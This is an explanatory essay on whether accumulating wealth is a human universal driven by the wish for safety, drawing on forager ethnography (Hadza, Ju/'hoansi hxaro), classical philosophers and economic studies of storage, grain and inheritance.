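# Is the accumulation of resources a human universal driven by safety? Evolutionary and economic accounts

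## What would it mean for accumulation to be universal and driven by safety?

Accumulation means building up a stock of resources beyond present use. A household accumulates when it fills a granary, enlarges a herd, buys land or leaves money in the bank, but not when it spends everything it earns, even if it earns a great deal. Writers since antiquity have argued about why people accumulate. One natural answer is safety, because a stock protects its owner against future shortage, illness, theft or attack. Other proposed motives are rank, providing for heirs, and simply liking wealth. The claim that accumulation is a human universal driven by safety combines a claim about how widespread the behaviour is with a claim about its cause, and either could be true without the other. "Universal" and "driven by" also have several senses each, so people who seem to disagree about the facts sometimes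 only mean different things by these terms.

### Stocks, flows and three kinds of wealth

Income is a flow, such as the grain or money a household receives each year, while wealth is a stock that the household builds from what it saves. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) start from this distinction in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, their study of house sizes across the archaeological record. The same distinction separates accumulation from acquisition. A hunter who kills a large animal has acquired a lot of meat, but nobody has accumulated any if the camp eats it in three days.

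Sharing a kill leaves nobody with a store of meat, but the hunter may have gained the goodwill of everyone who ate, and anthropologists count that as wealth too. *Wealth Transmission and Inequality among Hunter-Gatherers* (Smith, Hill and colleagues, 2010) defines wealth as any attribute of a person that contributes to a flow of valued goods or services, and divides it into three kinds. Material wealth is goods, land and livestock. Embodied wealth is strength, health and skill. Among the Ache of eastern Paraguay, the researchers measured it partly by adult body weight, which reflects health in childhood and is associated with the capacity to produce food. Relational wealth is ties to people who will help, such as exchange partners. This scheme doesn't require money or property law, and *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies* (Strauss and Shizuka, 2022) applies it to animals,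 with food caches as material wealth, fat reserves as embodied wealth and alliances as relational wealth.

Accumulation is easy to miss because people convert one kind of resource into another. Ortman and colleagues found that in larger preindustrial houses, storage took up a smaller share of the space. They infer that households turned bulky surplus into coin, compact valuables, or obligations created through gifts and loans. For the host, even a feast may be closer to saving than to consumption, because it can leave guests obliged to return the favor.

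If health and friendships count as wealth, as they do under the broad definition, then every child who grows up and makes friends has accumulated some, and the claim that accumulation is universal becomes true but uninteresting. It is also unclear what a surplus of friends "beyond present use" would be. The claim worth debating is therefore mainly about material wealth. Relational wealth still matters, though, because it can provide the protection that a safety account attributes to stored food. Someone with many friends but no stored food may be quite well insured. *Competition for Cooperation*, a study of relational wealth in a hunter-gatherer society, reports that people with more of it could draw on a larger pool of food donors when their own food ran short.

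Smith, Smith and Codding (2023), in *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, treat power, meaning influence or control over others, as a consequence of differences in wealth, though they allow that power also helps its holder gather more wealth. On this view, a chief's authority is a result of wealth rather than a fourth kind of wealth.

### Three senses of "universal"

In the literal sense, a behaviour is universal only if every person shows it. Accumulation is almost certainly not universal in this sense, because mendicant monks have deliberately given up property.

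A weaker and more interesting claim is that in every society, at least some people or institutions build up stocks of resources. This could be true even if most members lived hand to mouth. One society without any accumulation would refute it, so this is the version anthropologists can test against ethnographic records. Even if the claim is true, human nature might not be the reason. A habit can exist everywhere because people copied it from their neighbours, or because similar circumstances led them to similar solutions.

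Universality could also be a claim about dispositions, that every person would accumulate under the right conditions, whatever they do now. Calluses are universal in this sense. All normal human skin thickens under repeated friction, and people with soft hands haven't had enough of it. The Ache are a good reason to think about accumulation this way. Before they settled on reservations, they moved camp 75 to 100 times a year, according to the estimate Smith, Hill and colleagues use. A person who carries everything to a new site every four or five days has no use for a granary, so the lack of one is very weak evidence about what the same person would do with a permanent house that locks.

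The dispositional claim can therefore survive evidence that refutes the other two. This is a strength but also a weakness, because anyone can defend the claim by replying that the right conditions have not yet arrived. To make it testable, its defenders must specify those conditions beforehand (storable food, a settled home and secure possession are the obvious candidates) and accept that people who have all of them and still accumulate nothing would count against the claim.

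### Hunger and the two kinds of "why"

The phrase "driven by safety" is ambiguous in a different way, because people can want something for itself or for what it helps them achieve. A hungry person wants food for itself, which makes eating a final goal. A runner with no appetite who forces down porridge before a race wants it because it helps with something else, which makes eating an instrumental goal. An onlooker who saw only the porridge could not tell which goal the eater had. Money is the textbook instrumental good because it is useful for what it buys, but some people may still come to want it as a final goal.

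Biologists also distinguish between proximate and ultimate explanations, a distinction they owe to Ernst Mayr. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces a behaviour, while an ultimate explanation describes why natural selection favoured it. *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway*, a paper on why people do or do not keep up exercise, lists proximate causes of unhealthy eating, including metabolism, cravings, surrounding food cues and social norms about meals. The ultimate explanation of hunger is that ancestors who felt it and ate were more likely to survive and leave descendants.

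In everyday English "final" and "ultimate" mean nearly the same thing, but these two distinctions are independent. People eat because they are hungry, and hardly anyone eats to raise their fitness, the long-run contribution of descendants that selection favours. Hunger is therefore a proximate cause even when food is a final goal. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* points out that explanations in terms of intentions and motives are proximate in general. Some biologists think Mayr separated proximate from ultimate causes too sharply, because what organisms do also changes the environment that selects among them. Still, *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, which examines this dispute in the study of human cooperation, finds that both camps agree the two kinds of explanation are worth keeping apart.

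Accumulation could be "driven by safety" in two ways, which take quite different evidence to establish. People may save because they fear a bad year, in which case safety is their motive and wealth is instrumental. Alternatively, people in the distant past who liked having full stores may have survived famines more often, and their descendants may have inherited the liking without any thought of famine. An old man who counts his coins every night for pleasure would then want wealth as a final goal, but safety would still explain why such men exist.

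### Aristotle, Rousseau and Adam Smith

Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BCE, begins with the instrumental view that possessions, among which he counted slaves, are tools for living. No art needs unlimited tools, so the property needed for a good life is limited too. Once people trade with coins, a second art of wealth-getting appears, whose goal is money itself. Every art pursues its goal without limit, as medicine pursues health, so this one seeks money without limit. People easily confuse the two kinds of wealth-getting because both use the same property, but Aristotle writes that "accumulation is the end in the one case", while the other serves a further end.

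His account of why people slide from one to the other is less tidy than the usual summary. They are "intent upon living only, and not upon living well", and since their desires have no limit they want the means of satisfying them to have none either. That is not quite a love of wealth for itself. A person with bottomless appetites would want bottomless wealth as a mere instrument, so endless accumulation alone cannot prove that wealth has become a final goal. (Max Weber's much later account of a capitalist spirit, in which earning becomes a duty in its own right, fits the final-goal reading better.)

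In *On the Origin of the Inequality of Mankind* (1754), Rousseau traces accumulation to people comparing themselves with others. In his reconstruction, the earliest humans hardly thought about tomorrow. Later they settled in huts, gathered to sing and dance, and began to notice who did it best and to value public esteem. Property and serious inequality followed once it seemed useful for one person to hold provisions for two, and metalworking and agriculture greatly accelerated both. Eventually people laboured to raise their fortunes "not so much from real want as from the desire to surpass others". This is conjecture, as Rousseau more or less admits, but it implies that accumulation is a product of circumstances rather than a human universal, since people lived without it for a long time. Rousseau also reverses the link with safety, because in his account wealth creates the need for protection.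 His rich man has more to lose than anybody, lives in fear of robbers, and invents law and government to protect what he holds.

Adam Smith argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people toil for wealth because they want attention. On his account, the rich man enjoys his riches because they draw the sympathetic notice of the world, while the poor man goes unnoticed. Smith rules out necessity as the motive because the wages of the poorest labourer already cover food, clothing and a house. Thorstein Veblen later based a theory of conspicuous display on a similar idea.

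Later in the same book, Smith adds a second, less quoted explanation, that we come to value a well-made means more than its end. He describes a man who sells a watch because it loses two minutes a day and pays fifty guineas for a better one, yet is no more punctual afterwards. Smith thinks riches are like that watch, though the poor man's ambitious son discovers this only in old age. He also thinks riches offer very little protection. They keep off "the summer shower, not the winter storm", and leave their owner as exposed as ever to fear, disease and death. Smith's argument is that wealth fails to provide safety, but people may still seek safety through it. He himself remarks that a beggar sunning himself by the road "possesses that security which kings are fighting for". Thomas Hobbes had already argued in support of the kings that people must acquire more power just to secure what they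 have.

### What each motive predicts

These answers lead to different predictions, and the differences are sharper than they appear in eighteenth-century prose.

| Motive | Where accumulation should stop | What should change it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: wealth protects against shortage, illness, theft or attack | At a target level that suits the danger | More risk raises the target; insurance lowers it | Well-insured people with steady incomes save as much as exposed people |
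| Status: wealth brings rank, respect or mates | At no fixed amount, since it depends on what others have | The wealth of rivals, and whether others know that one is rich | People work hard for wealth that nobody else will ever hear of |
| Bequest: wealth goes to heirs | At what the owner wants the heirs to have | The number of heirs, their needs, and the owner's concern for them | People with nobody to leave it to hold on to just as much |
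| Wealth as an end: having it is satisfying in itself | Nowhere, though effort may slow it down | Mainly how easy it is to get more | People stop once their other purposes are served |

Watching somebody save does not reveal which row applies. A herder may keep thirty more cattle than the family needs for milk and meat. The animals will feed the household in a drought, but they also impress the neighbours, will pass to the sons, and may be pleasant to look at. The herder need not have decided among these purposes, and one animal can serve all of them until someone eats it. The wealth people leave at death does not reveal their motives either. A woman who saves for a long illness and then dies suddenly leaves a large estate, and her children inherit it whether or not she was also saving for them.

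Researchers can separate the motives for accumulation by studying changes that affect one motive and leave the others roughly the same. If herds shrink after a new insurance scheme covers drought losses, some of those cattle were kept for protection. If owners keep fewer animals once they can no longer show them off, some were kept for display. Adam Smith suggested an early version of this display test when he wrote that, for a man alone on a desert island, it might be doubtful whether a palace would add more to his happiness than a case of small handy tools. Similarly, if people change how much they accumulate when they gain or lose an heir, bequests are one of their motives. Any accumulation left after accounting for risk, insurance, visibility and heirs may be wealth sought as an end in itself, but it also includes whatever people accumulated for reasons nobody measured.

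Each of these tests can mislead. Smith, Hill and colleagues describe food sharing, help with children and protection in disputes as a kind of social insurance that most foragers can count on, so a researcher who looks only for insurance from a company or a state may mistake well-protected people for careless ones. Visibility also affects safety, since a man who hides his silver may be avoiding thieves. The hardest case is danger that comes from other people. The amount of grain a family needs for the winter doesn't depend on what the neighbours have, but the number of weapons it needs does. Accumulating for safety against rivals may therefore have no stopping point, and it starts to look like status-seeking or greed.

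All of this concerns motives, which are proximate causes. If herds stayed the same size after the insurance arrived, that would be evidence against the idea that herders keep cattle as a deliberate precaution. It would be weaker evidence against the idea that selection favoured a liking for cattle because herds once kept people alive. A desire for full stores could persist after the famines that produced it had ended. *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology* uses the term adaptive lag for cases in which an environment changes faster than organisms can adapt, so that their behaviour no longer suits it.

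## Do all human societies accumulate wealth?

Hunter-gatherers, or foragers, are the obvious place to look for a society that accumulates nothing, and the Hadza of northern Tanzania come very close. *Status does not predict stress*, a study of Hadza women, reports that the Hadza number about 1,000, of whom roughly 250 still live mostly on wild food. A camp holds about 30 people and moves every month or two. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Hadza do not store food and own little beyond clothes, knives, bows and arrows. A survey of forager wealth by Smith, Hill and colleagues records no inherited property and no accumulated material wealth among them.

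The claim that every society accumulates material wealth is false, or true only in a sense that hardly anyone would defend, such as one that counts a second knife as a stock. Even then, a Hadza with two knives can expect somebody with none to ask for one. It could still be true that anybody would accumulate under the right conditions. Whether that is plausible depends on why the Hadza have so little. Perhaps they don't want more, or perhaps they do, but either constant moving or their own neighbours stop them from keeping it.

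### Immediate and delayed returns

In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), the anthropologist James Woodburn, who did fieldwork among the Hadza, sorted foragers into two groups. In immediate-return societies, people eat their food soon after getting it and use tools they can quickly replace. In delayed-return societies, people work long before they see the benefit, for instance by building boats and fishing weirs or drying food for winter. In their introduction to *Property, Power and Ideology* (1988), Barnard and Woodburn connect delayed returns with a stronger emphasis on property rights. This makes sense, because people have little reason to spend a month building a weir if anyone can take the fish. Their examples of immediate-return societies include the Hadza, the Mbuti of central Africa, the !Kung of the Kalahari and the Batek of Malaysia.

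Woodburn wrote that immediate-return societies "systematically eliminate distinctions" of wealth, power and status, except those between men and women. On his account, people in these societies have to keep working to stay equal, and are not equal simply because they have nothing to be unequal about.

The scheme has weaknesses. Smith, Hill and colleagues prefer a continuous scale from small mobile groups to large settled ones, because mobility and population density vary by degrees. The !Kung, whom anthropologists now usually call the Ju/'hoansi, also fit the scheme poorly. They ate their food soon after getting it, but put years of effort into gift partnerships whose return might come a decade later. In *The Evolution of Equality*, McCall and Widerquist (2015) question the broader habit of treating egalitarian foragers as the baseline from which all other societies departed.

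### Moving camp and staying put

Most foragers that ethnographers have described move often. In one database of 312 societies, groups moved camp an average of 7.4 times a year, with a median of 5.5. Smith, Hill and colleagues also looked at 38 forager societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which anthropologists use for worldwide comparisons. Of these, 71 percent were nomadic or seminomadic and only three societies were fully sedentary. Land was purely communal in 19 of the 25 societies with data, and individuals could not inherit it in 28 of 31. But individuals did inherit tools, clothing or valuables in 19 of 29 societies. Foragers therefore have private property and pass it on, but they usually don't have much of it.

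Families that move often have reasons besides the weight of possessions to accumulate little. Granaries, permanent houses and fish weirs are of little use to a family that will soon leave, and most of what it does own is easy to replace because nearly any adult of the right sex can make it. Mobility also weakens anyone who tries to turn a surplus into power, because the others can move away. As a rough guide to how little goods matter in such a life, each fieldworker in the project estimated how much a one percent change in a family's material wealth would change its well-being, as a share of the effect of all three kinds of wealth together. The estimate was 0 for the Hadza, 0.05 for the Ache and 0.25 for the Ju/'hoansi. These are judgments based on months or years of living with people, not statistical measurements.

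Foragers can accumulate wealth when they settle in one place, as they did on the Northwest Coast of North America. Salmon return to the same streams there every year in enormous numbers, so a group had good reason to settle beside one, and a kin group that controlled the best stretch could exchange access for labour and political support. These societies had hereditary nobles, slaves and stores of durable valuables, as did the Calusa of Florida, who fished, and none of them depended on farming. In the cross-cultural sample, nine of the 38 forager societies had hereditary slavery and three more had social classes, so these were not isolated cases.

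A settled home isn't enough by itself to produce high inequality, though. The whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia and the Meriam of the Torres Strait live in permanent villages, yet have far less inequality than the Northwest Coast had. Low inequality does not prove that people accumulate nothing, since every household in a village could own the same full granary. Even in Lamalera, shares in the whaling boats were the most unequal form of wealth that Smith, Hill and colleagues measured in any of their populations. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one holder has everything, was 0.47 for boat shares and 0.24 for the quality of people's houses.

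The ethnographic record is also biased, because farmers had pushed foragers out of many of the richest habitats, where stores of food would have been easiest to build up, long before any ethnographer arrived. The foragers anthropologists met therefore probably accumulated less than earlier foragers did. This is a reason not to assume that all human ancestors lived like the Hadza, although Apicella and colleagues think the Hadza are one of the better models available.

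### Did foragers want more?

The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins gave the best-known argument that some societies do not accumulate wealth. In *Notes on the Original Affluent Society* (1968), he defined an affluent society as one where people easily satisfy all their wants, either by "producing much or desiring little". He argued that industrial societies try the first way but never become affluent, because wants grow along with output. Foragers took the second, which he called the Zen road, and so had plenty at a low standard of living. He noted that European observers had long complained that hunters ate everything at once and gave no thought to tomorrow. In 1634, for example, a Jesuit wrote that the Montagnais of Canada feasted as if their game were shut up in a stable.

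Sahlins later based his case on the claim that foragers worked three to five hours a day. Bird-David, in *Beyond "The Original Affluent Society"* (1992), argues that this was the weaker of his two arguments. The evidence on hours was thin, and Richard Lee's influential early count for the !Kung left out the time they spent preparing food. She thinks Sahlins should have pursued his other idea, that foragers trust their surroundings to provide. The Nayaka of South India, the Mbuti and the Batek all describe the forest, or spirits in it, as giving food to everyone as a relative would. Storing food would seem odd to someone who believes this.

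That trust has limits. Apicella and colleagues describe the Hadza as often hungry. Wiessner and Huang (2022), in *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks*, reject the idea of a lost paradise and describe Ju/'hoan life, past and present, as periodically harsh and full of anxiety. Barnard and Woodburn defend Sahlins's theory mainly for immediate-return societies, but concede that even there not everyone finds the hardship tolerable.

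Short working hours also don't prove that people have all they want. People who stop work after four hours may be satisfied, or they may see no point in a fifth hour because others will get whatever it produces. Apicella and colleagues compare Hadza economic life to a tax of nearly 100 percent. People taxed at that rate would seem content with little even if they wanted more.

### Demand sharing

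In hunter-gatherer camps, people with less ask for or take a share from people with more, which anthropologists call demand sharing. Barnard and Woodburn stress that people actively claim their share, sometimes loudly. Successful hunters play down their kills, and some stop hunting for a while to avoid being suspected of trying to raise their status. In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), the anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes mentions arguments and insults as part of the same process.

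There is slight evidence from the Hadza that people share less when demands are easier to avoid. A man who kills a giraffe cannot hide it, and everyone in camp gets some. He can sometimes hide honey, which he may then keep for his own household.

Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) tested sharing under that kind of privacy in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They interviewed 117 Hadza adults one at a time, away from camp. Dolan (2026), in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, reports that each participant saw a photograph of themselves next to a face-down photograph of a campmate, so they knew the other person was real but not who it was. A coin flip decided whether the participant started with eight tokens and the campmate with four, or the reverse. Each token was worth one dried banana chip. Participants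 could then give tokens, take them or leave the split unchanged. Earlier experiments had mostly let people give but not take, which made them poorly suited to a society where so much sharing starts with a demand.

Among those who started with more, 40.9 percent gave some tokens away and 30 percent took even more. Among those who started with less, 58.8 percent took tokens, often more than they needed to draw level. The most common single decision was to leave the campmate with nothing, which is compatible with the same abstract's statement that few participants were wholly self-interested. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* reports that just over 21 percent of decisions took everything. Because twelve tokens can be divided in thirteen ways, that can be the most common choice even though nearly four in five decisions left the other person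 something.

Both groups divided the same twelve tokens, so anyone who cared only about the final split, whether selfishly or fairly, would have chosen the same one from either starting point. Many evidently did not, since average results came close to real Hadza food sharing only when people started behind and could take. So Hadza equality doesn't need a private taste for equality to sustain it. It could rest on demands from people with less or on norms that others enforce, and this experiment cannot separate the two. An earlier experiment supports a role for norms. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that the number of honey-filled straws a Hadza person put into a common pot followed the habits of their current camp, not a fixed personal generosity.

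The result counts against the idea that the Hadza have equal shares because nobody would like a bigger one. But it is only limited evidence that they want to accumulate resources, because a person may want four more banana chips to eat that evening rather than store. The experiment also deliberately removed the watching neighbours who influence every real division of food in camp, so it is a poor guide to how the same people behave in public.

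Using this sort of evidence, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) find in *Egalitarianism is not Equality* that nominally egalitarian societies are often unequal in bodily condition, social ties, leadership, reproduction and several other respects, and that their members do not reliably prefer equality. They therefore propose to define an egalitarian society by how it works, as one whose circumstances let most people secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. Equality then results from people each defending their own interests by demanding shares, mocking the boastful or walking away. Stibbard-Hawkes has objected to news coverage that took this to mean forager equality is a myth. He thinks the equality is real but that people have misunderstood where it comes from.

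Hawkes points out in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that all the great apes have male dominance hierarchies, though none has significant wealth. A lack of property is therefore not enough to make a species egalitarian, which makes some active process of this kind more likely.

The account also complicates the claim that people accumulate resources for safety. A person who stops a neighbour from amassing meat or influence may be protecting themselves from a future boss. If so, a concern for safety helps limit accumulation, and the same motive could increase stores in one society and reduce them in another. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden write more about autonomy and status than about danger, so this is an extension of their argument and not a finding.

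### Attachment to possessions

A person could want to keep things without wanting many of them. People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. In the classic experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. About 90 percent kept what they were given, while people who chose freely between the two split roughly evenly.

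Apicella and colleagues tested whether 91 Hadza adults preferred to keep an item they had just been given. Each received one of two similar packets of biscuits and could swap it for the other, then did the same with lighters. Because chance decided which item a person got, people with no attachment to it should swap about half the time. People swapped 53 percent of the time in remote camps, but only 25 percent of the time near the village of Mangola, where the Hadza sold bows and arrows to tourists, who came in ten to twenty carloads a week in high season.

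The researchers give good reasons to doubt that more possessive Hadza had simply moved towards the tourists. Hardly any friendships connected the camps on the two sides of the lake, and among the remote camps, distance from the village made no difference. The researchers are more cautious about what in Mangola had changed people. The Hadza there had encountered money and trade, as well as new goods, paid work and Westerners with many possessions, and the experiment cannot separate these influences.

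So at least one part of a love of property, though a modest one, seems to depend on circumstances. A woman who won't swap her biscuits for nearly identical ones is attached to what she has, but her refusal doesn't show that she wants more. The researchers also leave open the possibility that the tendency is very old and that forager culture suppresses it. Some captive monkeys show the same tendency, and if this explanation is right, the remote camps would be the unusual ones.

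Contact with markets may also weaken demand sharing. In the token experiment, Hadza with more exposure to schools, wages and Swahili culture were somewhat less likely to correct a split that left them with less. In Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026), the lead author, Kristopher Smith, calls it ironic that this leads to more inequality. When people stop taking from those who have more, it becomes safer to have more. But the effect was small, and people who already had different attitudes may have sought out towns and wages.

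### Insurance in people

The Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia owned very few goods and relied on gift partnerships, called hxaro, as insurance. One partner gave beads, arrows or clothing, and the other gave something back later, with no fixed date or value. The gifts confirmed that each partner would take in the other's family in bad times, and this commitment mattered more than the objects. In the early 1970s the average adult had 15 or 16 partners, living up to 200 kilometres away. When water or food failed at home, a family went to stay with one of them. Smith, Hill and colleagues report that 93 percent of long visits were to hxaro partners, and estimates of the time people spent on such visits range from 3.3 to 4.4 months a year.

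Hxaro spreads risk as insurance does. Rain in the Kalahari is patchy, so drought rarely hits all sixteen partners at once. Partnerships also suit people on the move better than a granary, because stored food is heavy, mice can eat it, and neighbours can demand a share. Wiessner and Huang describe hxaro as storing in social relationships and stress how much long-term planning it took. The Ju/'hoansi kept up even unproductive partnerships because, one of them explained, "useless people often have good children".

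If relational wealth counts, the Ju/'hoansi did accumulate wealth, and unequally, since some people had 2 hxaro partners and others had 42. Safety was clearly one motive but apparently not the only one. Young adults had about 13 partners, which was enough to see them through hard times. The number rose to about 24 when their first child reached marriageable age and fell to 12 in old age. Hxaro played a large part in finding spouses, so much of the midlife increase probably had more to do with the children's marriages than with protecting the parents from drought.

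People owned more after cash arrived. In 1974, Polly Wiessner asked 51 people in and around a remote village in Botswana to lay out everything they owned and explain where each item came from. She did the same in 2017 and 2018 with 150 people across the border in Namibia. The average person owned 21 things in the 1974 village and 33 in the rural villages of 2018, while people with regular salaried jobs averaged 59. Gifts from distant kin or unrelated people fell from 23 percent of all gifts to 1 percent, and by 2018 few people knew hxaro, the traditional system of gift exchange, except from stories.

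A large part of the explanation is that meat spoils and money doesn't. A hunter with a whole antelope gives away what his family couldn't eat in time, so he loses little by sharing. Cash is worth as much to the giver as to the receiver, and it is easy to hide. Between 2020 and 2022, two Ju/'hoan research assistants recorded what 188 people did with their money just after payday, and 67 of them shared it with nobody. Salaried workers shared 7 percent of their money, while people who had harvested devil's claw, a medicinal plant that families gather together in the bush, shared 25 percent. Some people protected themselves from requests by buying on credit, because someone who owes the store most of this month's pension can truthfully say there is nothing left to share.

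This roughly fits the idea that the Ju/'hoansi had always wanted more goods and that their neighbours' claims had held them back, but cash was not the only change. The Ju/'hoansi of Namibia lost over two-thirds of their land and settled in villages, where nearby wild food soon ran out. Visiting families could no longer support themselves by hunting, so long-term guests became a burden, which further weakened hxaro. The shops also offered things that nobody could have wanted in 1974. Wiessner and Huang observe that people now regard their former wants as needs.

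It is unclear how much of the increase is accumulation in the strict sense. People spent 19 to 50 percent of their cash on food, depending on where the money came from, and 38 percent of salaries and 52 percent of pensions went to debts. The goods they bought were largely bedding, clothes and kitchenware for everyday use. People with salaries bought furniture, appliances and sometimes cars, often by going into debt. Wiessner and Huang had listed saving to cover risks among the uses of money that evolutionary theory would predict, but their summary of how people used it does not include such saving, even though serious seasonal hunger continues. Many of these households may have been too poor to save, and the goats and cattle that some now keep can serve as a reserve. State pensions and child payments also give them a steadier income than foraging did. Still, as the old insurance disappeared,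 the Ju/'hoansi with the most money spent it first on comfort.

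## When did lasting wealth appear, and what made it possible?

The Ju/'hoansi shared meat but kept cash partly because money lasts. To build up wealth over generations, a family needs goods that last, that it can keep others from taking without more effort than the goods are worth, and that it can pass on to its children. Many valuable things fail to meet one of these conditions. Hunting skill lasts for decades and can't be stolen, but Smith, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2010), in *Production Systems, Inheritance, and Inequality in Premodern Societies*, found that foraging success passed only weakly from parents to children among the Ache and Hadza. A daughter can inherit a garden plot, but where land is plentiful she gains little from inheriting it, because anyone can clear another plot nearby.

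Anthropologists call a resource economically defensible when it is dense and predictable enough to be worth guarding. Salmon streams on the Northwest Coast are defensible in this sense, unlike herds of wild antelope, whose location is hard to predict. Smith and colleagues think differences in wealth between families were quite small until at least 20,000 years ago. Lasting inequality became common only in the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago, although there are scattered signs of inequality from before then. Farming also began in the Holocene, so scholars long assumed that farming was the cause.

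### Surplus and storage

The archaeologist Gordon Childe gave the best-known version of this argument in 1942, when he wrote that farming produced more food than the farmers needed and that the surplus supported craftsmen, soldiers, priests and nobles. Darmangeat (2020), in *Surplus, storage and the emergence of wealth*, objects that foragers could produce a surplus too. In every forager society, working adults feed children, the old and the sick, so a captive could have fed a master. Farming also did not clearly make work more productive, since early farmers seem to have worked at least as long as foragers and to have had worse health. But farming did raise the output of each square kilometre, so more people could live on it, and they were easier to control than scattered nomads.

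In 1982 the French anthropologist Alain Testart proposed that the important divide was between people who stored food and people who didn't, whether or not they farmed. This explains the unequal salmon fishers of the Northwest Coast, who are a problem for Childe's theory. But stored food is not necessarily surplus, since a household that dries enough fish for the winter may have none left by spring. Darmangeat therefore asks why storage should lead to wealth at all, when it could simply feed everyone through the winter.

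The archaeologist John O'Shea offered an explanation based on safety. In a good year a household gives food to its neighbours in exchange for durable tokens, and in a bad year it trades the tokens back for food. On this account, valuables began as a kind of famine insurance, and some households ended up with more of them than others. But people who own such valuables are generally reluctant to trade them for food. Among the Tolowa of California, such trades happened but were unusual and somewhat inglorious.

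Testart thought that early wealth mainly served to pay social obligations, such as bride price and compensation for a killing. To see whether societies that make these payments also store food, Darmangeat assembled a database of 237 societies. The vast majority had both or neither. Six stored food but possibly or clearly lacked the payments. In one of these, the Tareumiut of Alaska, some men still became rich by owning whaling boats. Four or five other societies made the payments without relying on stored food, including the Calusa of Florida and the Asmat of New Guinea, who lived on fish and wild sago.

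Darmangeat proposes that wealth began when people made enough movable, durable goods that took a lot of work. In many societies a man without wealth earns a wife by working for her family. Once he can make something that takes months of work, he can give that instead. An Asmat man owed a canoe to his fiancée's father or brothers, and a large one took about two months to build even with metal axes. The Jivaro of Amazonia had not used such payments before, but they came to give imported rifles in place of working for the bride's family and to settle murders. On this account, storage usually accompanies wealth because people who store food tend to settle down and make other goods that take a lot of work.

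The idea explains the exceptions better than Testart's does, but it has its own exceptions. The Inuit made sledges and elaborate clothing but made little use of them for such payments, and Darmangeat doesn't explain why. If the account is broadly right, the first valuables had more to do with marriage and feuds than with hunger. Safety could still be a motive, since a man who can pay compensation for a killing has less reason to fear revenge from the victim's brothers.

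### Grain as something to seize

Economists have proposed a different reason why stores mattered: other people could take them. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, compare grain with cassava, a root crop. Farmers must harvest grain within a short season and store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry it away. Cassava can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest, so it is of very little use to a distant ruler.

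They also reverse the usual account, in which surplus comes before rulers. Suppose a village grows just enough grain to feed itself, and a ruler starts to take some of it. The population shrinks. Each remaining farmer has more land and produces more, so the population settles at a level where the farmers can feed both themselves and the ruler. The surplus exists because the ruler takes it. Without a ruler, an improvement in farming would have gone into feeding more children.

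To test whether growing grain led to political hierarchy, Mayshar and colleagues used a catalogue of more than 1,200 pre-colonial societies. Rulers might force people to grow grain, so grain and hierarchy could be linked even if grain did nothing to create rulers. The researchers therefore predicted each society's crop from how much better its land suited cereals than roots. Growing cereals was associated with considerably more levels of political hierarchy, while the productivity of the land had no positive effect. Societies that lived on roots and tubers had about as little hierarchy as societies that did not farm. The catalogue mostly describes the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, long after farming began, and some unmeasured feature of geography could still explain the pattern. A second test partly addresses this problem by using the exchange of crops between the Americas and the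 Old World after Columbus. Hierarchy increased where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots.

These results concern chiefs and states, but a society can have rich and poor households without either. Darmangeat raises this objection to an earlier version of the argument, and adds that having resources that are easy to seize is at best a necessary condition for wealth.

The theory also complicates the idea that people store food to be safe. A full granary protects a family from a bad harvest but exposes it to bandits and tax collectors. In the formal model, farmers grow cereals only where the extra yield makes up for what they expect to lose, and otherwise they grow roots, which nobody can steal. Fear of theft and taxation can therefore lead a family to store less food. Farmers may be better off under a ruler who drives off the bandits, even though he taxes them for his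 own benefit. However, Mayshar and colleagues give no evidence that bandits played this role.

### Inheritance in 21 societies

Storage and defence explain how one household gets ahead, but for the advantage to last, its children must keep it. *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues, 2009) measures how far they do by comparing parents and children in 21 populations of foragers, horticulturalists, herders and farmers. Horticulturalists grow crops in gardens, usually with plenty of land and without ploughs. The project included 43 measures of wealth, from body weight and exchange partners to cattle.

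The central number is the transmission coefficient, written β. If β is 0.6, then a family that is 10 percent richer than another will have children who are on average about 6 percent richer. If β is 0, the wealth of the parents says nothing about that of the children. Smith and colleagues report these averages:

| | Foragers and horticulturalists | Herders and farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of material wealth to a household's well-being, as a share of all three kinds | 0.18 | 0.60 |
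| Transmission coefficient for material wealth | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gini coefficient for all wealth, weighted by importance | under 0.2 | about 0.4 to 0.5 |

The first row rests on the fieldworkers' judgment, although a statistical estimate for farmers from separate published data was close to theirs (0.56 against 0.59). Livestock was passed down most strongly, with an average β of 0.67 among herders. Across all kinds of wealth, a child born into the richest tenth of a herding or farming society was about 16 times as likely to end up in that tenth as a child born into the poorest tenth. Among foragers and horticulturalists, the child born into the richest tenth was a little over three times as likely, a real advantage in societies that anthropologists often call egalitarian.

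Horticulturalists grew domesticated plants, yet they were no more unequal than foragers and passed on no more of their wealth, so growing crops is not enough to produce lasting inequality. Smith and colleagues suggest that land has to become scarce first, because only then is it worth keeping others off it and investing in terraces or irrigation for one's children.

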